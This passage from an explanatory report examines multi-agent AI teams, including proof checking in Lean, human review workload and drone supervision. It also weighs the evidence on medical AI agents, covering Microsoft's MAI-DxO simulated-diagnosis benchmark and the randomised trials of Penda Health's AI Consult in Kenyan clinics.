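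There is no agreed best team size. In Kim and colleagues' tests of teams of up to nine agents, one model did best with seven, while a stronger one gained little beyond five. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent, a measure of cost, was lowest with about eight agents building web applications, but the team's total cost kept rising with its size.

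### Thousands of agents in mathematics

These results seem hard to reconcile with the largest successes of 2026. In September, Live Science reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, or about 100 years of agent time if they all ran throughout. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute affects how much of the success can be attributed to the number of agents, though the proof has been checked by computer.

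The same month, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s. Dozens of agents took 11 days to rewrite the proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. They produced 13 million lines and about six billion tokens, roughly the total for 1.25 million of Kim and colleagues' trials, which averaged 4,800 tokens each.

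Adding more agents wasn't enough. In the first attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) helped build. Prove2Me keeps a map of all the statements to prove and how they depend on one another, which agents use to choose their next task. It also stores each statement separately from its proof, so one agent can build on a statement while another is still proving it. Many agents can therefore work on a long chain of reasoning at once, which makes the work more like the finance tasks than PlanCraft.

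*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later team of 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a time of 30 hours, apparently for the same run. That is about nine times as fast as the first team, but the later team used a newer model and had at least ten times as many agents, if the "dozens" in the first team were fewer than a hundred. So even in mathematics, speed may have increased less than team size.

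### What an automatic checker changes

Lean rejects any proof with a gap, however confident the agent was, so failed attempts are harmless and most human review is unnecessary. At one line a second, a person would need about 3,600 hours to read the Fermat proof.

Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of being right, and attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 500 attempts is right is

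1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

With a perfect checker, 500 poor agents therefore make one very good system. Now suppose that the checker always accepts right answers but also accepts a share f of the wrong ones. If p is the chance that an attempt is right, the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

When p and f are both 1%, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. This proportion doesn't depend on the number of agents, so a larger team produces more accepted answers, but the same share are wrong.

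Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written, but that statement may not be the intended one. Anthropic therefore used a second program to confirm that its version of the theorem matched the one in Lean's main public library.

Hospital wards seldom have a comparable way to test answers. Doctors can't try 500 treatments on a patient and keep the one that works. A treatment's result may take weeks to appear, and even then the doctor doesn't learn what another drug would have done. Feedback is quicker in a control room, where a pressure gauge reacts within seconds, but by then the agent has already opened the valve. There is also no complete written definition of "safe for this patient" that a program could test against.

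Partial checkers exist, such as prescribing software that can reject a dose above a set maximum, or an interlock that can stop a pump from starting while a valve is closed. They are worth having because they work the same way every time, whichever agent sent the command. But they only catch errors that someone anticipated, so a dose limit would not catch the wrong drug prescribed at a normal dose.

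### The human review load

Without a reliable checker, people have to review the work. In the hospital booking example, reviewing 1,000 decisions a day at two minutes each takes about 33 hours. A person who can review carefully for six hours a day gets through 180 decisions, so the hospital needs six reviewers. Twice as many decisions would require twice as many reviewers, however cheap the agents become.

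Teams of agents can add to reviewers' workload. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a centralised team averaged 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. If reviewers have to read every turn, a two-minute review would take nearly eight minutes, and 33 hours of reviewing would grow to about 128.

Reviewing only some of the decisions saves time but lets more errors through. Suppose 1% of the 1,000 decisions are wrong and reviewers spot 80% of the errors in the decisions they review.

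| Decisions reviewed | Hours a day | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 33 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| A random 100 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 9.2 |
| The 100 in which the agent is least confident | 3.3 | 2.6 | 7.4 |

The last row assumes that the agent's confidence ratings separate right from wrong decisions as well as GPT-5.5's did on τ-bench (discrimination score 0.72). If the ratings for right and wrong decisions follow bell curves of equal width, the least confident tenth of decisions contains about a third of the errors. Reviewing that tenth is better than reviewing a random sample, but most of the errors still reach patients. The 80% is also optimistic for someone on their 150th decision of the day.

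A second agent could review the first one's work quickly and cheaply. It would help most if it made different mistakes from the first, which is doubtful for two copies of one model. The operator can measure how much the reviewing agent helps by planting known errors and counting how many it catches.

### One operator and many drones

Supervision is harder when the agents control machines that keep moving while the operator thinks. Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems*, discuss two projects, one for firefighting and search and rescue, the other for guarding and inspecting sites such as power plants. They argue that the usual one operator per drone stops working as fleets grow. Keeping track of the whole situation gets harder, and it can become unclear who approved what.

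The prototype uses five language-model agents. When an operator gives a command, one agent splits it into subtasks, another finds the places on a map, and a third chooses the drones and plans their movements. The other two handle scheduled tasks and write summaries. Ordinary software does the calculations and sends the flight commands, and no drone moves until the operator has seen and confirmed the plan.

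Merritt and colleagues hope that one operator will be able to supervise a whole fleet this way, but their position paper gives no figure for how many drones one person or team can handle. They want future tests to measure whether operators still understand the overall situation, as well as whether the mission succeeds. They also warn that strong alerts can fix an operator's attention on one problem at the expense of the rest.

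The need for approval sets a rough upper limit on how many drones one operator can supervise. If each drone needs a decision every five minutes and each decision takes 30 seconds, ten drones take up all of the operator's time. The operator could approve one plan for the whole group, but would then have to spend longer on it or give each drone less attention.

Averages also don't show the worst moments. If the wind shifts during a fire, all ten drones may need new routes at once, and the last would wait four and a half minutes before the operator looked at its plan. A drill in which conditions change for every drone at once would be a better test than a routine flight of how many drones one person can supervise.

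## Diagnostic agents tested on simulated patients

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, is also a team, though a single language model plays all of its members. It diagnoses patients by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported a study in *Science* in which the system diagnosed 83% of very hard cases correctly, compared with 36% for general physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. All the patients were simulations based on written records.

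### How a case unfolds

Most medical AI receives a patient's symptoms, lab results and scans all at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), whereas a doctor has to decide what to find out. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the preprint that introduced MAI-DxO, Nori, Daswani and colleagues built a test closer to a doctor's job. They took 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025 and cut each down to a few sentences. One case starts with a 52-year-old man in an Argentine hospital who has a fever, low blood oxygen and cloudy patches on his lung scans.

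The system can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis, but it can commit only once. A second language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and reveals only what the system asks for. It refuses vague requests, so the system has to order a specific test rather than "blood work". If the file doesn't contain a result, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic one, because in pilot runs the reply "not available" had revealed which lines of inquiry were unproductive. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight as potentially problematic, none of which revealed the diagnosis.

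Each test adds to a bill based on one American health system's 2023 prices, and each round of questions counts as a $300 visit. A third model, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one and grades it from 1 to 5. A 4 means the core disease is right and treatment would be largely the same. Only a 4 or 5 counts as correct, so a near miss counts the same as a diagnosis that would lead to harmful care.

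The judge ran on OpenAI's o3, which also powered MAI-DxO in the preprint's main results, so the same model generated and graded MAI-DxO's diagnoses. To check for bias, physicians regraded 112 diagnoses, half from MAI-DxO and half from humans. They disagreed with the judge on only five, and in four of those they thought its grade was too strict.

### Five roles and one model

Microsoft designed the five roles with help from physicians. "Dr. Hypothesis" keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and updates it after each finding. "Dr. Test-Chooser" picks up to three tests that would best tell those diseases apart, and "Dr. Stewardship" looks for cheaper ways to learn the same thing. "Dr. Challenger" looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. "Dr. Checklist" makes sure the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent. After a structured debate, the panel asks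 more questions, orders tests, or commits to a diagnosis if it is confident enough.

字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article in Chinese, retells an example from the *Science* paper. A patient had been falling repeatedly for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve problems, ordered a series of tests and gave a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO found that the patient had had a gastric bypass and rarely ate fruit, so it ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy. Nerve damage might have explained the weak legs but not the gums, and Dr. Challenger's job is to point out symptoms that a diagnosis leaves unexplained.

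On average, the panel made much less difference to accuracy than this example suggests. In the preprint, o3 solved 78.6% of cases without the panel and 81.9% with it, a difference of about ten cases out of 304 that wasn't statistically significant. The clearer benefit was a drop in the average test bill from $7,850 to $4,735. A cheaper setup reached 79.9% for about $2,400 a case. Another setup, which ran several panels and combined their answers, reached 85.5% for $7,184, a significant gain in accuracy over plain o3.

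Weaker models gained more from the panel, and the average gain across models was 11 percentage points. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that much of the improvement in the *Science* study also came from stronger underlying models, with the best results from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that teams help less as single agents get better. Plain o3 was also an agent in this test, since it chose its own questions and tests. A hospital that already has a strong model would get most of the accuracy without the panel, so the panel's main benefit would be fewer unnecessary tests.

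### How the comparator changes the gap

In the preprint, the comparison group was 21 physicians from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They typed questions to the same gatekeeper and worked through an average of 36 cases each, all from the 56 most recent. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or other online sources, to keep them from finding the published answers. The physicians got 19.9% of cases right, and the best physician got 41%.

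Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the doctors worked without the textbooks and colleagues they normally rely on, and that 21 generalists were too few for broad conclusions. The number of doctors is the smaller problem. The doctors gave 764 diagnoses between them, and even the best doctor was right only about half as often as MAI-DxO, so luck can't explain the gap. The lack of references is more serious, because doctors with access to books or the internet don't work without them in current practice.

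The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that physicians in the *Science* study got 22% of the journal cases right without references and 36% with textbooks and web searches.

| Study and cases | AI system | Comparator | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, journal cases | 85.5% (several panels) | 19.9% (physicians without references) | 66 | 4.3 |
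| *Science*, journal cases | 83% | 22% (physicians without references) | 61 | 3.8 |
| *Science*, journal cases | 83% | 36% (physicians with references) | 47 | 2.3 |
| *Science*, emergency cases | 80% | 47% (physicians) | 33 | 1.7 |
| Preprint, journal cases | 81.9% (one panel) | 78.6% (plain o3) | 3 | 1.04 |

Access to references reduced the gap on the journal cases by 14 points, nearly a quarter, without any change in the AI system. Web access may have let some physicians find the published cases, which is why the preprint banned it, so 36% could slightly overstate their performance.

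The most obvious missing comparison is with specialists or teams from several departments, who, as IT之家 points out, usually handle cases this hard. Nori and colleagues had already asked in the preprint whether AI should be compared with one physician or with a whole hospital's team. The answer depends on where the AI would be used. In a remote clinic whose patients wait months for a specialist, a lone generalist with a search engine is a fair comparator. In a large teaching hospital, the same comparison would greatly exaggerate the benefit.

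The answers may also have been in the AI's training data, which would give it another advantage. In the preprint, MAI-DxO's developers guarded against this fairly well. They held back the 56 most recent cases until they had finished the design. Most of those cases were published after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older ones. This protection is weaker for newer models. If the *Science* study reused the same 304 cases, all of them were in print by the time GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026.

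### From rare diseases to ordinary emergencies

The journal picks its cases because they are difficult and instructive, so a high score on them may not carry over to everyday medicine. Nori and colleagues made the same point in the preprint. The emergency cases in the *Science* study were a response to this problem, and the system's accuracy on them fell only from 83% to 80%. This is the best evidence so far that a diagnostic agent is flexible across different kinds of cases.

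The physicians' score of 47% probably understates how well emergency doctors diagnose ordinary patients, since hospitals would have noticed if they misdiagnosed more than half of them. One reason may be that the test requires an exact diagnosis, which emergency doctors often don't need to make. Their first job is to decide who is in danger and who can go home, and the exact diagnosis may come days later from another department. The physicians also had to type, which suits a language model better than it suits them. The format of the test therefore probably explains some of the 33-point gap, though probably not all of it.

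The emergency records also make the task easier in one way. On the benchmark's website, *SDBench*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe these cases as closer in form to discharge summaries, which hospitals write when patients leave. By then, the hospital usually knows what was wrong, so the summary tends to include the facts that turned out to matter and leave out the rest. Some of the diagnostic work is therefore done before the simulation begins.

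In another *Science* study, OpenAI's o1 also outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency department cases, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). The study tested a plain model rather than an agent, so it is not evidence of how well agents choose tests, but it does make Microsoft's result less likely to be a quirk of its own benchmark. The epocrates summary still recommends using such models only to support doctors until studies have followed patients forward in time.

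### What a simulated patient leaves out

One of the preprint's examples involves a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitiser. Plain o3 pursued a possible reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO's direct question about hand sanitiser led the patient to admit drinking it, and the system reached the right diagnosis for $795.

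The question was a good one, but the patient's answer came from a gatekeeper with access to the whole case. A real patient might deny it out of embarrassment, or be too confused to answer. The doctor might then notice a smell, a tremor or an empty bottle beside the bed. In the simulation, nobody can examine the patient. The system receives examination findings only if it requests them, and they arrive as text that someone competent has already interpreted.

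The records are also unusually complete and accurate. Real files can be missing a scan from another hospital, list a drug that the patient stopped taking last year or contain somebody else's blood result. The gatekeeper, by contrast, always supplies an answer, and the results it makes up are consistent with the rest of the case. A system could therefore do very well in this test without checking whether any result is wrong. Planting errors in the case files and counting how many the system flags would be a simple way to test whether it checks.

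The simulation also leaves out most effects of time. Results arrive at once, and the patient doesn't get worse while the panel debates. Doctors often learn a lot by waiting a day or trying a treatment, but the system can do neither. It only has to name a disease, so its score doesn't cover the choice of drug, the dose or what happens at the next visit. Nori and colleagues also list practical matters that the cost of the tests doesn't reflect, such as discomfort, risk to the patient and whether the local hospital offers the test.

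The preprint's 304 cases included no healthy patients and none with harmless conditions, which is the most serious omission for everyday use. Nori and colleagues therefore couldn't measure false positives, and an agent that never told a patient that nothing was seriously wrong would not have lost marks for it.

Suppose 1,000 people come in with headaches and 10 of them have a dangerous disease. An agent finds 8 of the 10, but also wrongly suspects a dangerous disease in 99 of the other 990. Only 8 of its 107 warnings, or about 7%, are right. The 99 people may get scans, spinal taps or biopsies they don't need, some of which can do harm. Testing the agent on the journal cases wouldn't measure these false alarms, because every patient in those cases has a dangerous disease.

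The emergency cases are presumably closer to a normal mix of patients. But they resemble discharge summaries, which suggests that most of these patients were ill enough to stay in hospital. If so, the cases still leave out the people whom doctors quickly sent home.

### General-purpose agents and patient records

Agents that weren't built for diagnosis have done much worse. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenManus, an open-source agent run on Meta's Llama-4 model, and Manus, a commercial agent. One of the tests was AgentClinic, in which language models simulate a consultation and the agent has up to 20 exchanges to reach a diagnosis. Only OpenManus has results on AgentClinic, because Manus couldn't take part.

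On AgentClinic cases adapted from medical exam questions, plain Llama-4 got 51.4% right and the standard OpenManus got 48.1%. Liu and colleagues told OpenManus to act as a physician's assistant and encouraged it to use its tools, which raised its score to 60.3%. Its nine-point lead over plain Llama-4 wasn't statistically significant. The modified OpenManus also used about 12 times as many tokens as plain Llama-4 and took roughly twice as long, 69 seconds compared with 32.

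That extra computing looks inexpensive next to the price of medical tests, though Liu and colleagues treat it as a substantial cost. Nori and colleagues put the cost of running o3 at about 15 cents a case, and 12 times that would be about $1.80. Few hospitals would object to paying this, or to waiting another 37 seconds, for nine more correct diagnoses per hundred patients, but that gain could be due to chance.

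Its results on flexibility are worse. When the cases came from hospital records instead of exam questions, the same customised version of OpenManus fell from 60.3% to 27.5%. (Plain Llama-4 got 21% or 24%; the paper gives both figures.) MAI-DxO fell only three points between its two sets of cases, but the two studies used different cases, grading and models, and Llama-4 is well behind the models that Microsoft used in 2026. The contrast does show that good performance on one kind of case doesn't guarantee it on another.

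Some models rarely or never gave a diagnosis. GPT-4.1 scored 1.4% on the exam-based cases, and on a related set with medical images it reached the turn limit without an answer more than 90% of the time. MedGemma, a model built for medicine, did not commit to a diagnosis in any AgentClinic case. This probably has more to do with the setup than with medical knowledge, since Microsoft developed MAI-DxO mainly on GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 did better than the other plain models on a set of hard medical questions in the same study. Running out of turns is dangerous unless a doctor is waiting for the answer, in which case it is a fairly safe way to fail.

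The agent did best relative to the plain model on that set of 862 questions, MedAgentsBench. OpenManus answered 30.3% correctly and plain Llama-4 answered 23.2%, but OpenManus used about 100 times as many tokens. Answering multiple-choice questions is also even further from clinical work than interviewing a simulated patient.

The similarly named MedAgentBench instead puts the agent in a simulated patient record system, where it has to find information and sometimes act on it, for example by looking up a patient's latest potassium level and ordering a supplement if the level is low. This is closer to what hospitals are likely to delegate first, and it involves more autonomy than suggesting a diagnosis. Liu and colleagues cite a top score of 69.7% among 12 models in a virtual record system, which matches MedAgentBench's original results. Those models predate the rapid progress on other agent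 benchmarks, so the best agents would probably score far higher now.

Even a much higher score would need a breakdown by type of failure, because some failures are much more harmful than others. If an agent can't find a potassium result, a nurse loses a minute looking for it, but an agent that mistakes an old result for the latest one and orders potassium for a patient who already has too much could stop the patient's heart.

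### A study with real patients

*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 223 studies and found that research on these agents was still mostly benchmarks and controlled tests. Microsoft has arranged a study of MAI-DxO with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, involving real patients in the emergency department and elsewhere in the hospital. 字母榜 reports that the patients will interact with the system directly. 박 wrote in late October that the study had begun, while EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) described it as planned. The published results don't yet include patient outcomes.

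These patients will give the vague and contradictory answers that the gatekeeper didn't, and many will have nothing seriously wrong, so the researchers will be able to measure false positives. Their work will be a weaker test of flexibility, because the emergency records in the *Science* study came from a database built at the same hospital. Success there wouldn't show that the system works in a hospital with different patients, equipment and record-keeping habits.

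Missed diagnoses will also be harder to count than in the simulation, where the case file contained the correct diagnosis. If the system wrongly decides that a patient's chest pain is harmless, the patient may later go to another hospital or die at home, so a study that relied on Beth Israel's records would make the system look safer than it is.

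## A randomised trial of AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Researchers have already followed real patients in Kenya, although the system they tested, AI Consult, does much less than Microsoft's. It reads a clinician's notes during a visit and flags possible errors, but it can't order a test, write a prescription or change the record. The Kenyan studies therefore test a precondition for autonomy, the ability to judge a patient's case accurately, rather than autonomy itself. An agent treating patients in an ordinary clinic would have to make that judgement from hurried notes instead of a published case file.

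Penda Health, the company that built AI Consult, runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year of supervised practice. Clinical officers often have no doctor nearby to ask.

### How AI Consult works

When an officer finishes one part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, the software sends the notes so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. It also sends a summary of local treatment guidelines and examples of errors of different severity. Within about three seconds, the officer sees a green tick, a yellow bell or a red pop-up. Officers can ignore a yellow bell. They must acknowledge a red pop-up before continuing, but can still leave the plan unchanged.

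OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient whose blood test showed low haemoglobin and unusually small red cells. The officer diagnosed only tonsillitis, then added anaemia after AI Consult flagged it.

### The first study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared the two halves in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. A visit counted towards the AI group if every officer who saw the patient had the tool, and towards the comparison group if none did. The headline total is 39,849 visits, but the paper's two groups add up to 39,579, probably because somebody swapped two digits in the size of the AI group, which is 20,589 in the paper and 20,859 on OpenAI's page.

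The error rates come from a much smaller, random sample of 5,666 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes without knowing which group each visit was in. They rated the patient history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, where a 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
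| History | 17% | 32% |
| Tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (could be chance) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (could be chance) | 13% |

The widely quoted figures of 16% and 13% therefore cover only the later period. At first, officers often left red alerts unresolved. Penda then began coaching them, showing each officer how they ranked against colleagues and praising those who used the tool well. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, but stayed near 40% in the comparison group, where the software ran but hid its alerts. Penda had also fixed some slow responses by then, so the coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

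Officers with the tool spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit, compared with 13.0 minutes for those without it. An extra 3.4 minutes on each of Penda's 400,000 visits a year would add up to nearly 23,000 hours. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so longer visits may not be inevitable.

### Errors on paper and patients who recover

Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits. Together with the 13% reduction, this implies that reviewers found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Yet when Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, only 4.3% of the comparison group and 3.8% of the AI group said they weren't feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't respond.

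So most of the treatment errors the reviewers counted didn't stop patients from feeling better within eight days. Some of these errors, such as a missing follow-up plan, may matter later or not at all. In this trial, errors in the notes were a poor proxy for harm to patients.

The proxy has other weaknesses. When two physicians read the same notes, they agreed on whether there was a treatment error only a little more often than chance (a score of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Reviewers also saw only the officer's notes, so they couldn't tell whether an officer had never asked about a symptom or had asked but not recorded the answer. This could affect the comparison, because by the end of the study officers with the tool were writing notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 without it.

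OpenAI funded the study, selected the reviewers and employed several of the paper's authors. Its models also graded the visits, and GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that Goodhart's law may explain the larger effect, since the officers had already received advice from a similar model on what to improve.

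Patients' own reports aren't a perfect measure either. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Presumably some patients want an antibiotic and are content once they have it.

### The randomised trial

A second study measured patient outcomes much more carefully. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026), reports a trial that enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Randomising individual patients would have made the comparison less reliable, because officers would have applied what they learned from the tool to control patients too.

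The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group they were in, and kept trying if nobody answered. They lost touch with only 90 patients. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported event, also without knowing the patient's group.

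Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). But after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the result was not statistically significant.

The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups were spread differently across the clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 of the 675 patients were in the control group, while at Kawangware 329 of the 353 were in the tool group. In a hypothetical example, treatment at one clinic fails for 4% of patients without the tool and 3% with it, and treatment at another fails for 1% with or without it. If three-quarters of the tool group but only a quarter of the control group attend the first clinic, the overall failure rate is higher with the tool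 (2.5%) than without it (1.75%), even though the tool does not raise the rate at either clinic.

The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it depends on a statistical model and fewer than 200 failures. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a "23% decrease in treatment failures" without mentioning that the tool group had more failures. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but they aren't 14 independent confirmations, because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

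### Notes, prescriptions and red alerts

The physicians' panel also read the notes of 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. These effects are large, but officers could copy AI Consult's suggestions into the notes, so the panel was partly rating text written by GPT-4o.

The tool made little difference to the specific decisions that Agweyu and colleagues checked. Among patients with a fever, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment with the tool and 46% without it. With the tool, officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they saw, compared with 5.5% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Some of these groups were small, but if treatment had improved as much as the notes did, these results should have shown some sign of it.

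The panel then reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases, mostly so in 424, neutral in 40, somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 31, and plainly so in 11. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 716 cases.

Reviewing red alerts can't reveal the errors that AI Consult missed. The first study gives some idea of how many there were, since physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the tool's final response on treatment was green.

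An independent review found no serious harm attributable to the tool. By the rule of three, finding no cases among 4,693 patients puts the true rate below about one in 1,560, assuming the reviewers would have recognised any such harm. The article's abstract calls the tool "safe", but its discussion warns that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harm.

### How large an effect the trial could detect

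A trial's power is its chance of finding an effect that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. If p is the failure rate without the tool and n is the number of patients in each group, the smallest difference that a trial can detect with 80% power is roughly

d ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the typical size of a chance difference between the groups. The 1.96 sets the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 raises the chance of passing it from 50% to 80%. With p = 0.02 and about 4,850 patients in each group,

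d ≈ 2.8 × √(2 × 0.02 × 0.98/4,850) ≈ 0.008

The tool would have to cut failures by about 0.8 percentage points, from 2% to 1.2%.

That calculation treats every patient as independent, but patients who see the same officer share that officer's skills and habits. Ninety patients of one officer therefore provide less information than 90 patients of 90 different officers. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of patients by a design effect,

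design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per officer and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are. Agweyu and colleagues planned for a design effect of 1.5. With about 90 patients per officer, this corresponds to a ρ of only 0.006, so even a slight resemblance matters when each officer sees many patients. Dividing 4,850 by 1.5 leaves the equivalent of about 3,230 independent patients in each group, and the detectable difference rises to about 1.0 percentage point.

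The trial could therefore reliably detect a halving of treatment failures, as planned. The article partly attributes the trial's limited precision to a lower failure rate than expected, but the control group's 2.0% is exactly the rate the plan assumed. The real problem was that a halving is a large effect to expect from advice that officers can ignore. The adjusted estimate is a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, and detecting that reliably would take 30,000 to 40,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest changes in hospitalisations and deaths would take more than 100,000.

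### Why better decisions might not show

Treatment failed for 2% of the control patients, so the tool could help at most one patient in 50 on this measure. Many of the other patients had infections that clear up without treatment. If officers' errors caused half of all failures and the tool prevented 16% of those errors, failures would fall from 2.0% to 1.84%. That drop is about a sixth of the smallest difference the trial could reliably detect, and detecting it would take more than 350,000 patients.

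Two weeks is also too short to detect some of the most likely benefits. Untreated high blood pressure, for example, causes damage over years. Michigan Public describes a four-month-old boy whose officer thought he had a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate then led her to listen to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. A child like that could go home undiagnosed and still be well on day 14.

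The advice also had less influence than it might have, as officers fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts that the panel reviewed. Agweyu and colleagues wanted to study routine care, so they added no incentives to follow the advice.

Some control officers may also have already learned from the tool. The trial began four days after the first study ended, and 57 of the 106 officers in that study had been using AI Consult. Over that study's 11 weeks, the share of their visits in which the tool's first response to any part of the notes was red fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests they had learned to avoid common mistakes. If Penda assigned officers to the new groups without regard to the old ones, about half of the returning control officers had used the tool until days before the trial. That would make the two groups more alike and hide some of the tool's benefit.

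### How to read the result

The trial's senior author, Bilal Mateen, calls the findings "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. In the researchers' view, the tool appears safe and improves decisions. They think a large effect on patients is unlikely but a modest one is still possible.

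AI Consult cost about 4 cents per patient in model fees, so if it prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, preventing each one costs $8. Spending on antibiotics also fell by about 15 cents per patient, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis. Penda already had strong training and quality control, so the tool might help more in weaker clinics.

The best evidence for a more sceptical reading is *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers wrote a care plan, got feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient before comparing the original and revised plans, without being told which was which. The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and after 95% of visits they said the model had helped them provide better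 care.

The physicians who examined the patients saw little improvement. They found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback reduced this rate by 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Academic physicians who only read the notes saw a much larger improvement. In a subset of 59 patients, they found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was 16 points lower for the revised ones. For the same patients, the examining physicians saw a drop of only 4 points, which could again be chance.

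This is a direct reason for caution about the Kenyan results, because both Kenyan studies judged decision quality from notes. The Nigerian comparison also has weaknesses. Abaluck and colleagues chose the 59 patients because the first physicians' ratings were extreme or had changed a lot, and most of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic physicians may have been right that treating it would do more good than their colleagues thought. Nobody carried out the health workers' plans, so the study can't use patient outcomes to settle this.

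Together, the studies are good evidence that AI advice improves medical notes but weak evidence that it improves patients' health. A clinic could reasonably adopt the tool because it is cheap and might help, but it shouldn't assume that better notes mean healthier patients.

### From advice to action

GPT-4o was already old when the trial came out. OpenAI released it in May 2024 and was selling GPT-5.5 by June 2026. A newer model would probably miss fewer errors, so the trial may understate what such a tool could do today. But officers might still not follow good advice.

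An agent that acted on its own advice would avoid that problem, but nobody would be there to stop it from acting on bad advice. The panel rated 42 of the 1,000 red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. If 35% of Penda's 400,000 yearly visits produced one red alert each, and an agent acted on every alert, nearly 6,000 patients a year would be affected by such advice. The true number would be lower, since some alerts only ask for missing information.

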